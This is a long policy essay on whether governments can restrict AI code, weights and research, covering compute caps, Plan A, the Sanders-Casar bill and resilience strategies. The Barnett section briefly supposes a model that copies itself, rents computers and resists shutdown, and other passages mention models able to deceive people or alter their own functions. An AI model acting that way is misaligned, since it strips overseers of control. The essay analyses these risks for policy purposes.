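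In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit agreed that code is speech. But it held that Congress may regulate what a program makes a computer do, even if the rule incidentally limits what a programmer can express. Such a law has to pass only a moderately strict test. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act's ban on distributing tools that break copy protection passed, so Corley had to take down a DVD-decryption program and his links to other copies.

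The trial judge, Lewis Kaplan, had admitted that it troubled him to ban a program that was already all over the internet, but he granted the injunction. DeCSS stayed easy to find, but the law worked much better against companies. In 2009 Marilyn Hall Patel, the judge who had first ruled for Bernstein, stopped RealNetworks from selling software that copied DVDs.

Training code like microgpt resembles what Bernstein and Junger wanted to publish. It is short, people read it to learn how language models work, and it does nothing dangerous by itself, so an American ban on publishing it would probably fail in court. Weights have a weaker claim to protection because people don't write them and can't read them as a programmer reads source code. The Ninth Circuit panel left open whether the First Amendment protects even object code, the machine-readable form of an ordinary program. A court that followed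 *Corley* could treat a ban on publishing the weights of a model that builds cyberweapons as a rule about what the file does. A research paper in plain English has the strongest protection because it doesn't make a computer do anything.

Encryption ran on any computer, so anyone who had PGP's code had strong encryption. Premise 2, that anyone with the code can build a capable system, was therefore true of encryption. It is not true of frontier AI, because training a frontier model also requires tens of thousands of chips. A government that fails to restrict the code can still control the chips.

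Published weights are much more like PGP, because people who download them can run them. The best open-weight model needs about two dozen rented chips, and a small one runs on a laptop. American law would therefore probably let a government restrict weights more easily than code, and the government would also have more reason to restrict them. It would have to act before the weights were released, since neither the investigation of Zimmermann nor the injunction against Corley removed the copies other people already had.

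### What a ban on research would cover

Controlling chips is enough only while dangerous training needs many of them, and research keeps reducing the number needed. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) therefore propose capping training compute at 10^24 FLOP and banning some AI research. They call research restrictions controversial and "normally a bad idea", but they think a cap would fail without them.

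The MIRI team reasons partly from the fact that a given ability requires steadily less compute. If the requirement falls threefold each year, a legal run of 10^24 FLOP would match the largest runs of 2025 after a little over four years. The agreement would leave runs below 10^22 FLOP unmonitored, and even those would reach that level in about eight and a half years, provided the savings hold at that size. Governments would have to keep lowering both limits until they were monitoring home computers, which the team considers morally undesirable and possibly infeasible.

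Progress can also come in jumps. The team cites an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, nearly two years of progress at the usual rate. Inspectors might get no warning of another such jump. Someone might also find, as Byrnes expects, a method unlike deep learning that needs far less hardware.

Article VIII of the draft agreement would restrict research on better ways to train general-purpose AI and on training methods that spread the work over many sites or evade the compute limits. It would also cover the design and manufacture of better AI chips. An international body would divide this research into controlled work, which could continue under monitoring, and prohibited work. Countries would have to prevent prohibited work and could not fund, teach, publish or host it. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would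 stay legal as long as it did not advance general abilities.

Officials would struggle to apply that last distinction. The researchers who invented the transformer in 2017 were working on machine translation, which a regulator might well have classed as a particular use.

### How governments would check

Most of the draft's checks come from arms control. Each country would have an agency that kept in touch with researchers in neighboring fields, punished violations, and took reports from people who had accidentally discovered something prohibited. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they worked, and place auditors inside high-risk organizations.

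*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible methods for verifying such restrictions, including sting operations and lie detectors. Scher expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to work best for finding secret projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives informants 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher suggests a similar reward, perhaps with asylum for the informant's family.

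Another of his methods is to have inspectors at large data centers review the code for every large training run, so that they could reject any relevant method that wasn't already known. Suppose a secret group used a few hidden chips to discover a better way to train models. The group could still make the discovery, but it would want a large data center to build a powerful model with it, and the inspectors would keep the new method out of the largest ones.

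Most small experiments would go undetected. About half of the innovations that Barnett counted needed fewer than eight H100s, and Scher calls a cluster of that size effectively undetectable. The draft agreement would let anyone keep up to 16 H100s outside monitored sites. A ban on experiments this small would therefore depend on informants and on people's willingness to obey.

The closest legal precedent is the "born secret" doctrine in US nuclear law. Since 1946, the law has treated information about the design of nuclear weapons as secret from the moment it exists, even when a private citizen worked it out. In 1979 the government used this law to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the doctrine is constitutional. In 2001 the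 Energy Department used the same law to classify a private company's method of enriching uranium with lasers.

A ban on publishing AI methods would need authority of that kind, because the reasoning in *Corley* doesn't extend to a paper that only describes an idea. An international agreement could not provide that authority, since the Supreme Court held in 1957 that a treaty cannot override constitutional rights. Rules about paying for research programs or running training experiments face fewer obstacles because both activities are conduct, which governments routinely regulate.

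### Publishing the algorithms instead

The AI Futures Project's Plan A takes nearly the opposite approach to the same problem. Companies would keep their weights secret but would have to publish almost everything else, including their algorithms and code, so the law would make Premise 1, that the code is public, true. To keep AI from advancing too fast, the plan relies on a compute ceiling that the United States and China would raise gradually.

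The main purpose of publishing AI research is to help governments and companies make better decisions about AI. Outside experts could check whether a new model was safe, so officials would not have to rely on the staff of the company that built it. The second purpose is to make it harder for companies and governments to abuse their power. As Astral Codex Ten explains, any company with the same amount of compute could use the published research to build a comparable model. According to the plan's forecast, about ten companies in three to six countries would have at least a quarter of the leader's compute by 2035. Publication would also weaken the motive to look for better algorithms, because a company gains little from a discovery that its rivals receive at once.

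Under the plan, research centers could publish algorithms without publishing weights, because weights are much larger. The plan would limit the data leaving a center to about a megabyte per second and put a copy of all of it online. At that rate, a new algorithm would take about a second to send, but a terabyte of weights would take almost twelve days, and the public could see the transfer.

The AI Futures Project doubts that secrecy would work well, because a researcher can often memorize an algorithm. It very roughly estimates that about 67% of algorithmic progress would spread if everything were published, 47% if researchers worked at guarded sites but could go home, and 14% if they could neither leave nor communicate with anyone outside.

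*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* says that American and Chinese regulators would also jointly ban "egregiously dangerous" research directions under the plan. But if somebody found a method that needed only a few chips, compulsory publication would give it to everyone, and the compute ceiling would no longer matter. A ban would help only if regulators recognized the danger before the decisive result was public.

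The choice between the two plans depends largely on whether the best new methods work only at large scale. If they do, as experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest, publishing algorithms mostly helps organizations with large data centers, which the ceiling already limits. If they don't, keeping them secret, as MIRI proposes, is safer. Plan A could also fail for political reasons. Astral Codex Ten warns that a government might ban open weights but leave out the duty to publish algorithms.

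### Small laboratories and the spread of censorship

Byrnes thinks progress toward human-level AI depends on people who play with toy models and post their papers and code online, and that their research would get little scrutiny under either plan. He doubts that public campaigns against AI will dissuade them, partly because the campaigns concentrate on language models, which these researchers dislike too. Almost everyone he can think of who does the most dangerous work already describes it in safety terms such as "robustness" or "controllability", and he thinks most of them are sincere. A regulator would have to pick out the dangerous ideas from many harmless-looking papers before anyone knew which ideas would work in a large model.

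Kapoor and Narayanan worry more about what governments would do with such powers. They argue that rivals can match frontier abilities within months, so a government that wanted to stop the spread would have to restrict open-weight models, then online access to closed ones, and might soon control what research people can share. The powers would probably become permanent, because people will be able to misuse later digital technologies too. Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of such measures to say in advance where they would stop.

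The MIRI draft only partly answers whether code and research can be restricted. It lists what it would restrict but lets the international body change the definition, and it says the ban may have to expand to cover other kinds of AI. Scher concedes that officials could use some of his methods for political repression without good safeguards.

But restrictions don't always grow. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves describe a bill that Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced in 1995, after the Oklahoma City bombing. Its first draft would have criminalized distributing any bomb-making instructions online, but the version that passed covers only people who knowingly help someone commit a crime.

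### How many people a ban has to reach

Supporters reply that a ban does not have to cover everyone who can program. Scher and colleagues counted about 2,700 contributors to six leading models. They estimate that the top companies have around 5,000 technical staff in total, and quote David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, who said he would trust fewer than 150 people to build a frontier model with a giant computing budget. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and tens of millions know the basics.

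A government could keep track of 5,000 people, and perhaps of 70,000. Barnett adds that a secret state program would struggle to recruit top researchers unnoticed, although some might move to a country that refused to cooperate. But the smaller counts cover people who have worked on large models, and if Byrnes is right about toy models, the next important discovery may come from someone those counts leave out.

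A ban could also do a lot of good without stopping anyone from thinking, because most researchers want a legal job and the respect of their colleagues. After a conference at Asilomar, California, in 1975, biologists accepted voluntary guidelines that ruled out some of the most dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA. Limits on publication would slow even the researchers who carried on, because new methods usually build on other people's. For example, OpenAI built GPT on the transformer, which Google had published.

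Scher guesses that if frontier AI research became a crime, the effort going into it would fall to between 1 and 10% of its previous level, though he calls the figure speculative. If it fell to 10% and progress slowed in proportion, the compute needed for a given ability would fall by about a tenth each year instead of two-thirds. It would then take about 42 years, instead of four, before a legal training run of 10^24 FLOP could match the largest runs of 2025. The delay would probably be shorter, since the remaining researchers would choose the most promising ideas, but even half of it would be about 20 years.

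### When AI systems do the research

These replies assume that people do the research, which is becoming less true. Barnett thinks restrictions aimed at human researchers will be far less effective if AI systems can find better methods by themselves. As Scher notes, most AI research now requires both experts and computing power. Once AI systems can do the research by themselves, it will require only computing power. The owner of such a system can run as many copies as the available chips allow, without recruiting researchers from other laboratories.

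AI systems that do research would be easier to control than human researchers in one way, because reading everything an AI system writes raises fewer legal and moral objections than reading a person's email. Companies already scan their customers' requests for prohibited uses. Governments could require them to scan for AI research too, or allow only approved models to run on monitored chips. Scher also suggests that an agreement could keep new models bad at AI research, for instance by limiting computer code to 5% of their training data. This rule would be costly for companies that sell programming tools, and it would not affect models that people have already downloaded.

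The scanning and the approved lists work only on chips that inspectors have found. Anyone with two dozen hidden chips can already run Kimi K3.1 Pro, but it is unclear how much such a model could discover without expert help. Karpathy's agents, for example, cut nanochat's training time by only 11%.

In its 2025 draft, the MIRI team judged that existing models did not obviously help much with AI research. By November 2026, METR had attributed most of a doubling in Anthropic's rate of progress to such help. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to an August report by IFP, a Washington think tank. If a model that can do this research unaided becomes public before any agreement exists, enforcing a ban will depend on finding hidden data centers,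 which Scher already considers the hardest part of the problem.

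## Proposals to cap or halt AI development

Current laws impose requirements on large training runs but don't forbid them. Three detailed proposals would go further. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would cap training compute. The AI Futures Project's Plan A would set a limit that rises over time, and a bill in the US Congress would ban AI systems with certain abilities. The first two depend on a deal between the United States and China, while the bill would bind Americans regardless of what China did.

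### A fixed cap on training

The MIRI draft would stop AI from becoming more capable until development can continue without risking human extinction, war or catastrophic misuse. People could keep using the models they have. A coalition led by the United States and China would forbid training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor those above 10^22. The cap is a hundredth of the compute used in the largest runs of 2025. Beam and Nemotron 3 Ultra, two models that anyone can download, exceeded it in pre-training, so no company could legally train them again.

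Barnett, a co-author of the draft, outlines how governments would enforce the cap. They would move every large cluster of AI chips into data centers open to inspection, and track chip production so that new chips went only to those sites. Equipment there would check that nobody was training a forbidden model, ideally without revealing what else the chips were doing. If governments didn't trust the equipment, they could demand to see every job in full. As a last resort, they could switch the chips off and let a rival's inspectors confirm that the chips had no power, but then nobody could earn money from running existing models.

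The draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s alone. Such a cluster costs about $640,000 and, at 40% of its peak speed, performs 6.4 × 10^15 operations a second. To reach the cap it would need

10^24 / (6.4 × 10^15) ≈ 1.6 × 10^8 seconds, or about five years

so a single small owner could hardly break the rule. Sixty such owners, linked over the internet, could do it in a month if they lost no time to slow connections. This is why the draft also restricts research on decentralized training.

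Better training methods are a greater threat to the cap. In one year, 16 H100s can perform about 2 × 10^23 operations, one five-hundredth of the number used in the largest training runs of 2025. If better methods cut the computation needed for the same result threefold each year, and this holds for clusters this small, an unmonitored cluster could match those runs in less than six years. If a research ban slowed progress to a tenth of its present speed, this would take about 57 years.

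The draft also assumes that existing models are safe enough to leave in use. Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could cause a catastrophe itself, if it could substantially help to build another that could, or if somebody could modify it to do either. If an open-weight model were dangerous in this sense, governments would have to monitor every cluster able to run it. Sixteen H100s have 1.28 terabytes of memory, slightly too little for Kimi K3.1 Pro at four bits per parameter. Sixteen H200s do arithmetic at the same speed but have about 2.26 terabytes, which is enough. A limit based only on speed would therefore let some owners run the best open-weight model without being monitored.

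Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. In September 2026, President Trump repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). In November, after talks with President Xi, he said some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

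Barnett points to the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union let each other inspect nuclear sites despite deep mistrust. The treaties are a good precedent for intrusive inspection. They are a weaker guide to whether a country would agree to turn off its chips, because data centers bring in billions of dollars from customers, while missiles earned nothing.

### A ceiling that rises

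Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, would let AI become more capable slowly and in public over about a decade. Scott Alexander lists its chip rules in Astral Codex Ten. Chip factories, their customers and the data centers that house the chips would register with the government and accept inspection. Customers would need permission to resell chips, and data centers would need strong protection against cyberattack. Anyone training a model would have to enter basic facts, such as the size of the training run, in a public database and be able to prove which code was running.

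The chips would eventually contain cryptographic software that let either the American or the Chinese government halt them at any time. If that technology isn't ready soon enough, the deal would have to rely on cruder off switches. The deal is meant to work without trust, because either side could stop the other's chips if it saw cheating. Smaller powers would receive a share of the world's compute in return for joining. These rules would apply to companies rather than the owners of phones and laptops.

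Efficiency gains in AI training weaken a fixed cap more than a limit that rises over time. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, a secret project with a thirtieth of the compute the leading laboratories had when the agreement began would need about three years to match what they could do then. By that time the legal laboratories should be well ahead, and their systems could help defend against the secret one. They would help less against a model that can design an epidemic, which remains dangerous however far behind it falls.

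Under the plan's separate rule on copying, the two governments would stop large companies from training new open-weight models after 2030, but nobody would search private computers for old ones. Alexander accepts that this is a real loss of freedom, but thinks open-weight models might disappear anyway. He estimates that the latest ones cost more than $100 million to train, and doubts that companies will give away models that cost $10 billion. He may be right about the best open-weight models, but his argument is less convincing for models somewhat behind them, since Beam's main training runs cost roughly $30 million.

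The ban depends mostly on China. Alexander expects that an American ban on serving Chinese models would achieve little, but that a Chinese ban on producing them would work.

The ban's start date is a weakness in the plan. In the essay, Alexander expected open-weight models to become as capable as Claude Fable and Mythos in 6 to 12 months. By early December, about five months after Plan A appeared, K3.1 Pro had matched Mythos 5 on simulated corporate networks. If open-weight models keep trailing the frontier by less than a year, a ban that starts after 2030 will leave the public with models roughly as capable as the leading ones of 2029. The plan can keep only later abilities from spreading.

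### The Sanders and Casar bill

The broadest proposal before a legislature comes from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. Sanders's office announced it on September 3, 2026, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, and the sponsors unveiled the bill three weeks later. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit their plans before developing an advanced system and get the department's approval before releasing it.

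*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an early summary by the bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence in two parts. The first covers AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second covers AI able to plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity", including the overthrow of the US government. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) describes the version unveiled later in September as covering a system that exceeds human cognitive ability. This difference matters because AI will presumably match people at most tasks before it exceeds them. The early summary's wording on easy modification also matters for open weights, since five hours of fine-tuning on one gaming card can change what a downloaded model does.

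The maximum penalty for a person would be 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company could face what the sponsors call "the corporate death penalty".

According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the bill would ban both superintelligence and any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning one that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six such characteristics, including the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, to get around restrictions and hack into computers, to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, and to modify the system's own functions. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that showed even one of them, and the criminal penalties would cover reckless violations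 as well as deliberate ones.

Reason, a libertarian magazine, argues that the ban would cover AI already in use. Its best evidence is the sponsors' statement in September that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI", both of which are listed traits. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he welcomed the medical breakthroughs AI might bring. According to the sponsors' summary, the new agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which suggests the sponsors expected companies to repair some existing systems rather than destroy them.

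The critics' reading still seems right for leading models. Karpathy's agents found improvements to nanochat by themselves, which is automated AI research on a small scale. Almost any chatbot can deceive someone if a user asks it to write a convincing lie. Removing an ability is also hard, as Moonshot found when it tried to limit K3.1 Pro's hacking skill. A narrower bill could set the level of each ability at which the ban applies.

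Unlike MIRI's agreement and Plan A, the bill would clearly cover an individual with a downloaded file, because it uses the word "possess". Recklessness in criminal law usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk, so a hobbyist who keeps K3.1 Pro on a rented server might be committing a crime, especially after reading a news story about its hacking skill. The hobbyist could still keep microgpt. The bill would do little about people who don't tell anyone they have a prohibited model.

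Like the classified test in the June executive order, a ban on certain abilities doesn't become outdated as training gets cheaper, but a developer might not discover that a system is illegal until after making it. Reviewing development plans would reduce this problem for companies, but someone training a model at home would be unlikely to submit a plan.

A ban in the United States alone would also leave foreign developers free to continue. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, urged the Senate in 2023 to create an AI agency. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) accepts that a temporary pause, even one of several years, may be necessary, but he opposes a permanent ban by one country. The Sanders-Casar bill would direct the government to seek international agreements, and its sponsors also want to use export controls.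 Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, object to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement.

Several employees of AI companies support the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, but Cappelletti thinks it is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. In November Casar suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs better AI, and thought some Republicans might vote for it. Such a narrow ban would be easier to enforce against a company with thousands of chips than against a hobbyist with a few. It would need careful drafting, though, because the existing bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and, according to Reason, never defines it.

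### Whether restraint by the leaders binds anyone else

The leading developers have proposed their own limits. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, though smaller-scale research would continue. Anthropic also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and said it would wait 14 days before using each new model for capabilities research. The AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

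On the same day Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A laboratory would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that their suggested yardstick was perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. It follows directly from the loss:

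perplexity = e^loss

microgpt's perplexity falls from 27 before training to about 11 afterwards. A lower figure means better prediction.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would, if limited, push laboratories toward more reinforcement learning. Beam's results support him because it became much better at programming during post-training, which trains a model to complete tasks rather than predict text. A company could therefore stay under a perplexity limit and still make its model far better at programming or hacking.

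Even with a good measure, a cap would bind only the laboratories that accepted it. If the leading American laboratories stopped completely and Moonshot kept its pace, Moonshot would catch up in about three months. Catching up might take longer if followers depend heavily on distilling the leaders' models, as one US official believes, because they would have no better models to copy. They could still reach the level at which the leaders had stopped, and then publish their models' weights.

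Restraint by leading AI companies can give governments a few more months to act, but it can't maintain a cap on AI development by itself. Roll Call quoted Casar's objection that relying on voluntary commitments based on companies' own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry."

### How governments could lose the option

A government might reasonably prefer to wait for clearer evidence before adopting any of these plans. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett asks whether a government that waited could still restrain AI. He lists fifteen developments, in four groups, that could make restraint harder or impossible, and judges how easily governments could reverse each one.

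| Group | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control over hardware | Owners learn to defeat chip monitoring | Governments lose track of existing chips; chip production spreads | None |
| Training limits stop working | None | Decentralized training improves; research restrictions fail | Better methods cut the compute needed; a new kind of AI appears, or models gain dangerous abilities from extra computing in use |
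| Dangerous models exist | None | None | Somebody trains one; somebody releases one; one that can survive without human help gets loose |
| Politics | AI companies gain influence; states refuse inspection; nobody punishes violations | Society comes to depend on AI; power shifts among countries or war breaks out | None |

Nearly all the items in the last column are information, either methods or weights. Unlike a government's decision on a treaty, the discovery of a better algorithm can't be reversed. The argument from simple code is strongest here. Public code doesn't prevent governments from restraining AI today, but every published improvement permanently reduces what they can achieve by controlling chips.

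The developments also reinforce one another. For example, smuggled chips make decentralized training more useful, and better methods make a small hidden cluster more dangerous. The worst case would be a dangerous model that could rent computers, copy itself and resist shutdown. Barnett cites a RAND report on extreme responses, such as shutting down the global internet or setting off high-altitude electromagnetic pulses to disable electronics. Even those might fail, because some data centers are shielded against such pulses.

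Barnett sees no clear point of no return. Nobody knows how many untracked chips are too many, how to predict a model's abilities before its developer trains it, or how to measure whether a system could drive dangerous AI research by itself. If experts can't say whether the yearly saving in compute is 3-fold or 60-fold, they can't name the year when a hidden cluster will be enough. Governments might learn only afterwards that they had passed the point, so he advises them to act early.

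His conclusion deserves some caution because he works for MIRI, which favors a halt, and he helped write the plan whose survival he examines. The ratings in the table are his own judgements, and he gives no numbers to support them. A government that can't identify the point of no return may have already passed it or may have twenty years left. Some changes could also make restraint easier, such as better monitoring equipment or a frightening accident that persuades rivals to cooperate.

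But his recommendations are much milder than a halt. He wants governments to find out where existing chips are, require new ones to report their location, keep chip manufacturing concentrated, develop monitoring equipment, track what AI systems can do, and talk to China. He argues that slowing or steering AI would require largely the same tools as stopping it. So most of these steps are worth considering even for someone who thinks a halt would be a mistake, though governments that plan to rely on lawsuits or companies' own reports would need them less.

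### Whether enforcement needs a surveillance state

Critics of Plan A shared Andreessen's fear of a government that watches every computer, and called the plan's chip rules an Orwellian dystopia. In his reply in Astral Codex Ten, Alexander distinguishes the direct harm of a rule from the harm of enforcing it. A ban on cocaine directly takes the drug away from people who enjoy it, and enforcing the ban also leads to no-knock police raids, street searches and drug cartels. The surveillance objection concerns the harm of enforcement.

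Alexander compares the plan to the American rules for Xanax and other controlled medicines, which go beyond registration and inspection. Drug factories and pharmacies must also show that they can keep thieves out, and pharmacies enter each sale in a database that every doctor in the state can read. A month's supply of Xanax still costs only $14. Alexander, a psychiatrist, finds the rules extremely annoying because doctors fill out more forms and patients sometimes miss their medicine through errors or shortages. But he thinks the rules have not burdened most other people, and he expects chip makers to be easier to regulate because they are fewer and larger.

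He guesses that the rules would raise chip prices by a few percent. The price of a given amount of computing falls about 30% a year, which would offset a 5% increase in roughly seven weeks.

The comparison with medicine rules answers the charge of intrusiveness as it applies to Plan A today. The medicine rules are, if anything, more intrusive, since they record what individual patients buy, while Plan A's registers go no further than the data center. But medicine rules can still work when plenty of Xanax reaches people without a prescription, because each stolen bottle harms only a few people. A single stolen file of model weights could be copied and used around the world, so an AI agreement needs far stricter enforcement to achieve its purpose.

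A more serious reply is that ordinary chips eventually catch up with today's specialized ones. Unlike a dose of Xanax, the amount of hardware needed for a dangerous model keeps shrinking. A good gaming card now does arithmetic at about a quarter of the speed of an H100. If such cards improve by a factor of 1.4 a year, they will match today's H100 in about four years, though not in memory or connection speed. A rule written for chips as fast as an H100 would then either cover millions of game players or need a higher limit, even as better methods made each chip more useful for training.

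Alexander answers that the world's total consumer computing power grows slowly, and that a tax or a redesign could stop people from using it to train AI. This addresses growth in the number and speed of devices, but not reductions in the computing power needed for training, which make the devices people already own more dangerous. To handle those reductions, Plan A has to rely on its rising ceiling and on finishing within about a decade.

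Alexander also points out that people already accept a lot of surveillance. Banks know whom their customers pay and may report suspicious payments. After a mass shooting in Canada in February 2026, OpenAI disclosed that about a dozen employees had earlier debated whether to tell the police about the killer's conversations with ChatGPT, and that the company had decided not to. Plan A would reduce this kind of surveillance by requiring consumer AI services to keep no record of conversations. That might also make misuse harder to catch, because a company without records could easily miss an attack spread over many requests.

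These examples show that critics of chip rules often overlook worse intrusions, but they don't show that further intrusions would be harmless. The other two proposals would be more intrusive than Plan A. MIRI's agreement would require interviews with researchers and inspection of any cluster above 16 H100s. Determined enforcement of the Sanders and Casar ban on possession would require searching private computers. Barnett would also limit small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips and steer those buyers to rented machines. That would spare individuals from inspection by leaving more of the hardware with large companies.

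How intrusive Plan A becomes depends on when it starts and how quickly the computing power needed for training falls. In its scenario, governments adopt it only in 2028 or 2029, when the danger is obvious, and follow it for about ten years. If a dangerous ability takes 100,000 H100s to train in 2026 and the requirement falls threefold each year, a single gaming card will be enough around 2038, near the end of the plan. If the requirement falls tenfold each year, and this holds for small training runs, the date is around 2032. Governments will then have to choose, only three or four years into the plan, between monitoring private computers and giving up control of that ability.

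## Preparing for diffusion instead of preventing it

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan think governments should plan for the loss of such control long before one gaming card is enough. In "AI as Normal Technology", their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they agree that the methods are widely known and that costs keep falling. But they argue that a government that can't control who has a model can still limit the damage people do with it by strengthening defenses such as email filters, software patches and laboratory checks.

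### One barrier or many

Kapoor and Narayanan oppose nonproliferation, which means keeping a dangerous capability from spreading to more people. They expect restrictions to delay the spread by a few months at most, because open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only months. They also think a policy that depends on scarcity is brittle, because one leaked file of weights or one cheaper training method could defeat it overnight, and the harm would be worse if nobody had prepared. Restrictions would also leave fewer companies supplying models, so a flaw in one model would affect more products. Similarly, computer worms spread widely in the 2000s because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows.

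Other defenses, such as spam filters and browsers that warn about fake websites, work whichever model the attacker uses, and they work just as well against human swindlers. They also have more information than an AI writing a persuasive email. The AI can't determine whether the user is selling shoes or stealing passwords, so a ban on writing such emails would stop honest users too.

In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan answer the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI's unpredictable new abilities justify extraordinary government action. They call an intervention more extraordinary the more it restricts people before anyone has shown harm, burdens people who did nothing wrong, and bypasses the normal process of making law. The Commerce Department's June letter to Anthropic would score high on all three counts because it responded to a feared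 attack, cut off Anthropic's ordinary customers, and involved no vote in Congress. Kapoor and Narayanan are open to some controls. They call export controls on chips a modest intervention, and they think testing models before release could help if it gives defenders more time.

They admit that their own policy has a practical weakness. Resilience needs new laws, steady funding, and cooperation among many agencies and businesses, and the US government is not known for doing this well. A president alone can issue an order to a few AI companies. Many separate defenses are less brittle than one, but they may be much harder to set up.

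### Cybersecurity and biosecurity

The best precedent for resilience is computer security. In the early years of the internet, teenagers could bring down major shopping sites, and worms caused billions of dollars in damage. Companies responded by paying people who reported flaws, testing software automatically, making browsers and operating systems safer, and sending out patches faster, while governments did not respond by restricting access to computers.

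Some of the testing tools were already superhuman. Fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of malformed inputs to see which ones make it crash, find flaws at a scale no person can match. Anyone can download one, but they became mainly a defensive tool because software makers know their own code and can test it before attackers do. Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to benefit defenders in the same way, if somebody pays to test the systems of schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses, not just technology companies.

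The precedent is weaker for the latest models. A fuzzer finds a crash, and an expert then has to work out how to turn it into an attack. Fasano and colleagues describe Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview as the first model that could build a sophisticated attack from start to finish on its own. Such a model can give an unskilled attacker a complete attack, which free fuzzers never did.

In biology, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that a terrorist with a model's advice would still have to get the materials, use specialized equipment, and learn practical skills that no manual teaches. Governments could track dangerous materials, require companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their orders, and ask trusted experts to look for gaps in the safeguards by trying to make something dangerous with an AI's help. These measures would also help against a terrorist who never used AI.

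Screening DNA orders is itself a chokepoint. It works as long as buyers have to get DNA from companies that check, and it would fail if cheap machines let people make their own. Masks, disease monitoring and vaccines are more robust because they don't depend on stopping the attacker.

### Adaptation buffers

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, explains why controls on AI misuse weaken over time. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), she distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier from those aimed at a fixed capability. Monitoring the frontier means watching the few largest data centers. Toner compares controlling a fixed capability, such as helping a novice make smallpox, to controlling nuclear weapons in a world where a bomb needs less and less uranium, until inspectors have to worry about the traces in ordinary soil.

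Toner proposes using the adaptation buffer, the period between when people can clearly see that AI will have a dangerous capability and when that capability is widely available. In that time, governments could teach the operators of power and water systems what attacks to expect, build the newest models' abilities into defensive software, and plan how the economy would recover from a major cyberattack. For biology, she suggests stockpiles of protective equipment, vaccines that work against many pathogens, and better disease monitoring. She offers these as examples and isn't an expert in cybersecurity or biology.

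Earlier warning and slower spread can both lengthen a buffer. If testers recognize a dangerous capability six months before the first model has it, and open-weight models match that model four months after it appears, defenders have ten months to prepare. Toner therefore supports trials that measure how much AI helps novices with biological weapons, as well as limited delays in making new capabilities widely available.

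How long the buffer lasts depends largely on when developers publish model weights, because people can download a model years before they could train an equivalent one at home. A rule delaying the release of open weights could therefore add far more time than most other controls, if China adopted it too.

The time available also has to be long enough for the work. Maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw that Mythos Preview had found, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). A four-month buffer is ample for one such patch but may be far too short for a hospital that has to replace old equipment or a government that wants a universal flu vaccine. Toner writes that she doesn't "particularly like our chances" of adapting if progress is very fast or several threats arrive together.

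### What the delay of Mythos Preview achieved

Anthropic tried something close to Toner's proposal in April 2026. Instead of releasing Mythos Preview to the public, it gave about 50 partners access through Project Glasswing so they could find and fix flaws in important software. It also committed $100 million in usage credits for the model, according to Anthropic's launch page.

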